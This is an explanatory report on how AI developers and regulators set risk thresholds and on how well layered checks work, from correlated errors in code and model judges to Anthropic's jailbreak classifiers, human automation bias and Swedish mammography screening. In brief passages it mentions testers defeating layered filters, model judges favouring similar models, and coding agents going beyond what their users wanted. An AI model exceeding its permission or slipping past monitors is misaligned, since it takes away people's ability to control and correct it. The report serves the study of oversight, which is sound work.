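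Capabilities are easier to test than risk, which also depends on what people do with the model. An invented example shows how a company could derive one kind of threshold from the other. Suppose that it accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes an additional biological attack. For small probabilities:

added risk per year ≈ attempts per year × added chance of success per attempt × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

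If 20 people a year would try and there are no safeguards, the model can raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.0001 ÷ 20, or 5 in a million. This is the capability threshold above which the company has to add safeguards. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the company can accept an increase 100 times as large, or 5 in 10,000. Above that level, it needs better safeguards or has to withhold the model.

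The weak point is the assumption of 20 attempts, because nobody knows the real number. If it is 200, the risk is ten times the limit, even with the same test results. Koessler and colleagues still see several reasons to write down a risk threshold. A company that sets its limit in advance finds it harder to rationalize a convenient answer later, and it can compare spending on biological and cyber risks on one scale. It can also replace a safeguard with a better one, because the limit applies to the outcome, not the method.

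Whoever chooses the limit also has to decide how far a model's benefits can offset its harms, whether the cost of safeguards counts, and what to do when all the estimates are uncertain. These questions are as much political as technical, and setting a capability threshold settles them implicitly. For example, a company that sets its threshold at "significant help to novices" has already decided to accept the risk from slight help.

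At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the context of use. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

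### The EU's code for frontier models

The EU made part of this promise a condition of compliance. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since August 2026.

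A company that signs the code has to explain how it decides whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The code names four risks that every company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

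The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, capabilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 42%. If earlier models gained about 10 percentage points in the months after release, as users found better prompts and tools, the company should treat the tier as already reached. The code contains no formula for the margin. The company sets both the tier and the margin, and the Commission can ask it to justify them.

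This is more demanding than Article 9 in one respect, because it requires the company to allow for what it doesn't know. But the company still decides what counts as acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that the AI Act itself requires only that measures against systemic risk be proportionate and take severity and probability into account.

### The companies' own frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made an early comparison of three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three companies set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient, and all planned evaluations to bring out a model's full capabilities. They differed in what would trigger a safeguard and how firm their commitments were.

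The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds set lower so that staff have time to prepare. Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind's policy is to make it generally available only if an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate.

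Anthropic has made the largest change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include an unconditional pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that pledge and rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argues that if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's pause may reduce the total danger very little. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline.

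The choice of baseline can decide the result of such a test. OpenAI's threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before powerful chatbots existed. If a company instead compares each model with those already on the market, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% over the previous level multiply the original risk by about 2.6. OpenAI's fixed baseline prevents this, but under its framework the company may still relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must disclose the change publicly and find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

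Company bodies make the final decision in each case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which predates Anthropic's rewrite, describes the arrangements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind relies on internal safety councils. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of its directors.

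New laws have also led companies to write more documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework's processes apply to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. A company's internal policy can therefore be stricter than its legal filing, and outsiders need to know which one the company will follow when they conflict.

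In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state a numerical risk tolerance, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

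These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. The criteria also favour numerical limits, and Koessler and colleagues consider the estimates behind such limits too unreliable to base release decisions on. But a company can state its conditions for a pause in terms of capabilities, so unreliable estimates cannot explain why those conditions are missing. Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, a task that requires no probability estimates.

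### One model from threshold to release

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a well-documented case, though it predates the company's current policy. The policy at the time required stricter protections against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that reached a capability threshold. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

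In one test, Anthropic measured the marginal risk of Claude Opus 4 over the internet by asking participants to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a good plan is still far from a working weapon.

Anthropic applied the stricter protections as a precaution because it decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had been able to do for earlier models. It did not conclude that the model had crossed it. Uncertainty was therefore a reason not to release the model without safeguards, and the safety margin in the EU's code has the same effect.

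The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past them. To make the model harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required a second person to authorise some kinds of access. It then released Claude Opus 4 with these protections and, on the same day, Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the lower standard.

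In terms of the earlier formula, the test roughly measures how much the model helps someone plan an attack. It doesn't measure how many people would try, how often a better plan leads to a successful attack, or how many determined attackers would get past the classifiers. Anthropic's policy set no limit on the yearly probability of an attack, so nobody could compare the residual risk with one. The policy did determine which safeguards had to be ready before release, which an outsider can check more easily than a probability.

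### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case is meant to connect such tests and safeguards to a claim about residual risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, and proposes that developers justify their decisions to develop or deploy a system by that standard. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks.

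Engineers who specialise in safety cases have doubts about how AI researchers use them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and revise it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues find that work on frontier AI concentrates on deployment, when a developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests have found no serious problem. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash.

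They also object to missing steps in the arguments. One published template goes straight from test evidence to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack". This is a zero-error claim, which no number of clean tests can establish. A more defensible version would cover how often such an attack could occur, why the tests resemble what attackers would do, and what would stop an attack if the tests had missed something.

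A safety case covering a frontier model's whole life would include choices about training, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record these choices together with the hazards they address. They also disagree with researchers who think an organisation's safety culture matters mainly for less capable systems, and suggest that it may matter more as models become more powerful and opaque.

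Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases because he thinks that asking a developer to argue for safety harms its reasoning. He thinks the developer should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues recognise the danger of what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision someone has already made. They think assessing risk throughout development can prevent it. That would make careless decisions easier to find, but it may not solve the main technical problem. Engine designers know from long experience which design choices prevent which failures, while AI developers often don't know whether a change in training has removed a dangerous tendency or taught the model to hide it.

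### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Two of the largest developers have since asked for limits that would bind the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He writes that although "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", the right choices can make them very small. His five principles for a federal law would legally require much of what the companies now do voluntarily.

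Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the laws Amodei proposes. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and again before release. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as in bank supervision. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set the thresholds for further progress.

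The essay gives no values for these thresholds, so "unacceptable" could mean more than 50 casualties, as in Anthropic's October draft bill, or something stricter. The powers in the November proposal do apply earlier in a model's life. This matters for loss of control, because a model could do harm during training or internal use, before any release that a regulator could block. Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect a company from liability.

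Anthropic has already taken some of these steps, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. It postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for part of the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose.

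The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that risk reports and tests would constrain a company determined to comply only on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its own policy. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would recognise that it can't be. The second omission concerns acceptable risk. Amodei has promised to stop if he concludes that AI cannot be built safely, but he has not named the evidence that would persuade him.

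On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared industry standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains, the limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might lose control of something they could no longer understand. The limits could rise as safety measures improved and human abilities grew. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

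OpenAI suggests setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly from one model to the next, so companies could see early that they were approaching a threshold. But they would have to test on the same text and count it in the same units. A model can also become much better at hacking through further training or better tools without predicting ordinary text any better. OpenAI would therefore use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Altman calls the whole proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

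## What controlled experiments show about automated and human checks

A company that promises adequate safeguards has to know how often its second check misses what the first one missed, because the formula for dependent layers uses that figure. Researchers have studied shared failures since the 1980s, first in ordinary software and later in language models and in people who supervise machines. In most of their experiments, the second check added less protection than they would expect from its own error rate. A large Swedish trial of breast screening had a much better result.

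### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In 1978, engineers proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. The Airbus A310 used a related idea for its wing flaps. Two programs ran side by side, and if their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Both arrangements work only if the versions rarely make the same error.

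Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

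All of the programs passed more than 99% of the million tests, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. In the most striking case, a Virginia program failed 323 tests, and a program from another university, Irvine, failed all of them too. The Irvine program failed only 936 of the million tests, so the two would be expected to share about 0.3 failures if they failed independently.

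Many of the shared errors were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults and estimated that about half involved two or more programs. They did not think the specification was to blame.

But the same mistake did not always produce the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results only when rounding matters. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on only eight tests. An engineer therefore has to run two checks on the same cases to find out how much they overlap, because comparing their designs isn't enough.

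The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and it didn't measure how well voting would have worked. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used the same specification with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors in the million further tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many pairs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given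 size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much bigger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped: single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. Part of this gain came from limiting the effect of one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times.

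The published counts could be explained by a mistake that about 18 of the 48 programs share and that appears in 419 tests. A three-program vote would fail on those tests whenever at least two of its members have the mistake. That is true of about 31% of all possible groups, and 31% of 419 is about 130. Voting protected against a mistake only when no more than one member of the group made it.

Results from one specification are weak evidence about software in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems, 12 models and five languages. A vote among five programs raised the average share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs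 would have solved roughly 95%. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the wording of the request. These were contest problems with exact specifications, and vague specifications would probably make shared misunderstandings more likely.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

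A second language model is a cheap way to check the first, but it may make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

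Suppose a check accepts an answer when two models agree on it. If each model gets 80% of the questions right and their errors coincide only by chance, both are wrong on 4% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the check accepts a wrong answer on 2.4% of all questions. If they chose their wrong answers at random, it would be 1.3%. The figure would be higher than 2.4% if the models also tended to fail on the same hard questions.

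Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but shared errors weaken the check whatever their cause. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on their errors more often than weaker ones did, even when different companies had made them. Two accurate models can still let fewer wrong answers through in total, because each makes fewer errors, but the second catches a smaller share of the first one's errors than its test score suggests.

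Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is more likely to be rejected by the next firm than if the models' errors were independent.

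Voting among many models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting can't show when the minority is right. Checking answers against a database of the statutes might, because the database holds information that doesn't come from the models.

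Companies also use one model to grade another's work, which is a slightly different kind of check. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They then measured how alike each judge and each model were on multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

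similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement here is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Without this correction, two highly accurate models would look alike simply because both are usually right.

All nine judge models tested by Goel and colleagues gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Meta model as 67% correct, although they had scored 41% and 51% respectively on the multiple-choice questions. When the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, similarity to the judge still correlated with higher marks, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They also compared 130 models from different developers and found that errors became more alike as capability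 rose, in line with Kim's result.

They could not make a model less similar while keeping its ability fixed, so they did not establish that similarity causes the higher marks. Both studies also relied on multiple-choice questions and on models that newer ones have surpassed. The studies of code and Colombian law suggest that the problem has continued into 2026, but little comparable evidence exists about advice or long tasks, where people would most like an automatic check.

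### Filters around a model

The classifiers that Anthropic put around Claude Opus 4 are a second layer behind the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of an early version on an older model, using 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get past the model's safety training. Of these, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. The second layer therefore missed roughly 5% (4.4/86) of the attacks that the first had missed, a rate that companies rarely publish.

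The classifiers needed 23.7% more computing, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. An earlier, stricter prototype withstood 183 outside testers, who spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single approach that would work on all ten forbidden questions, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Determined testers have nevertheless defeated layered filters, including the improved version in a public trial in February 2025.

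A later version refuses far fewer harmless requests and adds much less computing. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use and adds about 1% to computing. On a million harmless requests, that is 500 refusals, compared with the 3,800 implied by the earlier version's increase in refusals. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

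Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so that result doesn't imply a failure rate of one in 198,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented the system at a research conference in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), but the figures are the company's own. They also concern a narrow range of harms, mainly help with weapons, for which a company can specify fairly clearly what to block.

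During development, Anthropic made two improvements by giving its checks new information to examine. The early version had one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. Replacing them with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic also found that a probe of the model's internal activity and an external classifier each caught things the other missed.

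### People who check machines

Automation bias is easy to produce in a laboratory. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some also had an automatic aid that pointed out problems and was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had the aid noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, having stopped looking at the gauges that would have shown them the error.

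Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A good AI system would make far fewer errors, so the study shows how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, not how often they would see them.

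Training doesn't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI critically. The doctors worked through written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received only correct advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%. The trial was small and used no real patients, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had been taught that it could be wrong.

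European law relies on human overseers to catch discrimination, a less visible kind of error. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants given a discriminatory system followed its recommendations as often as participants given a system designed to be fair, so their oversight did not correct the discrimination. Those who used the fair system made less biased choices, though their own prejudices still affected the result. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

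This result suggests that Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires overseers to be able to override a system, may not be enough to prevent discrimination, since the participants had that ability. Discrimination is hard to see in a single case because a rejected applicant may have been weaker than the others. Comparing a thousand decisions by sex or nationality can reveal a pattern that an overseer could not see in individual cases.

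Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies may make matters worse by giving faulty systems an appearance of safety. He proposed that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports their form of oversight, and then submit this justification to public review. He did not propose removing human reviewers, but under his approach human review, like any other layer of assurance, would count only if it had been tested.

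*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest summary of older experiments, combining 106 studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to improve results when the people were better at the task, but adding people tended to worsen results when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

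Those studies predate today's models and mostly measured average performance, whereas a safety check is meant to prevent serious harm. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten trivial answers but stops one fatal dose lowers the average score and still saves a life. A hospital assessing the value of its pharmacists would therefore need to count errors by severity.

At least one later study found a benefit when AI checked people's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes a tool at 15 clinics in Nairobi that checks clinicians' records during a visit and warns them of possible errors. Independent doctors who rated a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The clinicians made their own decision before the tool commented, and they could ignore its advice. Patients' own reports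 of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. The tool used a model from OpenAI, which took part in the study.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Coding agents ask users for permission before running commands or changing files, which makes each user a safety layer. In *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. It called the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

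The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous request and no others will approve 99.9%. To find out how many dangerous requests users catch, a company would have to plant harmless imitations and count the refusals.

Other figures do suggest that many users stop checking each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. That approach gives no protection against a single command that deletes the only copy of a database.

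Anthropic's alternative to asking users is a classifier that decides which actions may go ahead without their approval. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Without a comparable figure for human users, nobody can say whether the classifier is better or worse than asking them.

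### Breast screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is already a form of layered assurance. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few specialists to keep this up. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could take over part of the second reader's work without increasing the number of missed cancers.

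Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read by standard double reading or with AI support, and HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that they excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

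The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found that 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it was good evidence that detection had not fallen. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results with their colleagues in *The Lancet*. They concentrated on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These include the errors that got past every layer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection figures, and epocrates'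 *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* gives the sensitivity and specificity:

| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

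Screening with AI found more cancers while false alarms stayed level, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Fewer misses usually mean more false alarms, but screening avoided this trade-off because the AI added information about which scans needed a second look.

The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and found that it was not. Some accounts claim more than the trial established. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but the difference, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, was not statistically significant. It amounts to about 11 women among the roughly 53,000 in each group.

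The numbers also leave a question about the extra cancers. AI support found about 75 more at screening, yet only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the remainder would probably have turned up at the next screening. Others might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Such cases also raise sensitivity, because it is calculated as

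sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

and a harmless cancer adds to the top and the bottom alike. The European expert panel thinks overdiagnosis is not the main explanation, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

MASAI tested one AI system in one Swedish programme with mostly experienced radiologists. It tested scan sorting and reading support together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the benefit. The reading support could have caused the automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues found, but any such effect was too small to cancel the gains.

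A trial of this length can't show what happens to radiologists' skills after years of AI support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a possible sign of lost skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop. If the cause was lost skill, doctors become a less reliable fallback the longer they rely on an AI that works well.

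### When a second check adds protection

Much of the difference between the failures and the successes depends on what information the checker has and when. The Swedish software examined every scan before any radiologist had given an opinion. *ScreenTrustCAD*, another Swedish study, kept the readings more independent. Its radiologists could not see the AI's result, and a scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Adding this third reading improved on double reading alone.

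A second person who looks at the same screen as the first adds much less. When Skitka and her colleagues repeated their flying experiments with two-person crews, the crews made about as many automation-bias errors as individuals. Changing the order of work can help even when everyone has the same information. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, ask for it, or wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often than when it simply appeared with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which is a problem for software vendors.

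The experiments provide less evidence about the effect of time, though it clearly matters. A pharmacist who approves 400 drafts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds to check each draft and the patient's record. The arrangement in MASAI concentrated scarce attention where the risk was highest. The hospital could do the same by having the AI's checking program send unusual doses to two pharmacists and routine repeats to one. But this depends on accurate sorting, because a dangerous draft that the program classifies as routine gets the least attention.

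Overseers need the authority to overrule an AI system, but the Joint Research Centre's participants had that authority and seldom used it to correct unfair advice. The safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, could have braked before a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but she was not watching the road. Overseers also need a standard for when to overrule the system and an employer who won't punish them for the delay this causes. Researchers have rarely tested these conditions in experiments, so the evidence for them comes mostly from interviews and accident reports.

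The evidence for feedback is better. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did, though the tools were no harder to see. Errors also become rarer as an AI system improves, so a human checker finds a smaller share of those that remain. In later experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the misses by inserting short sessions in which targets were common and volunteers learned immediately whether they were right.

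This gives the hospital a second reason to plant errors among its drafts, besides measuring how many the pharmacists catch. If 1 draft in 1,000 is dangerous and the hospital adds a planted error to 1 in 100, pharmacists meet errors 11 times as often and can hear within minutes about each planted error they missed. Planting errors takes some of the pharmacists' time, and the hospital needs a safeguard that removes any approved planted error before anyone dispenses the drug.

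## What road data show about driverless cars

A driverless taxi company, unlike the hospital, doesn't have to plant errors to measure its failures, because crashes leave records. Police have also recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, so a regulator can compare the risk from the AI system with the risk from the people it replaces. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes enough data for a detailed comparison.

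### What counts as safe enough

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister concluded that authorities could license automated driving only if it promised to do less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". The commission also put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian calculation, so it didn't consider a reduction in total harm sufficient on its own.

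Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter test. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads must be safer with them than without them (The National Law Review, *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, 2026). In an invented example, drunk, tired or distracted people drive a tenth of all miles and crash six times as often per mile as careful drivers, so the average crash rate is 1.5 times the careful drivers' rate. A car that crashes 20% less often than average would have a positive balance of risks but still crash 1.2 times as often as a careful driver.

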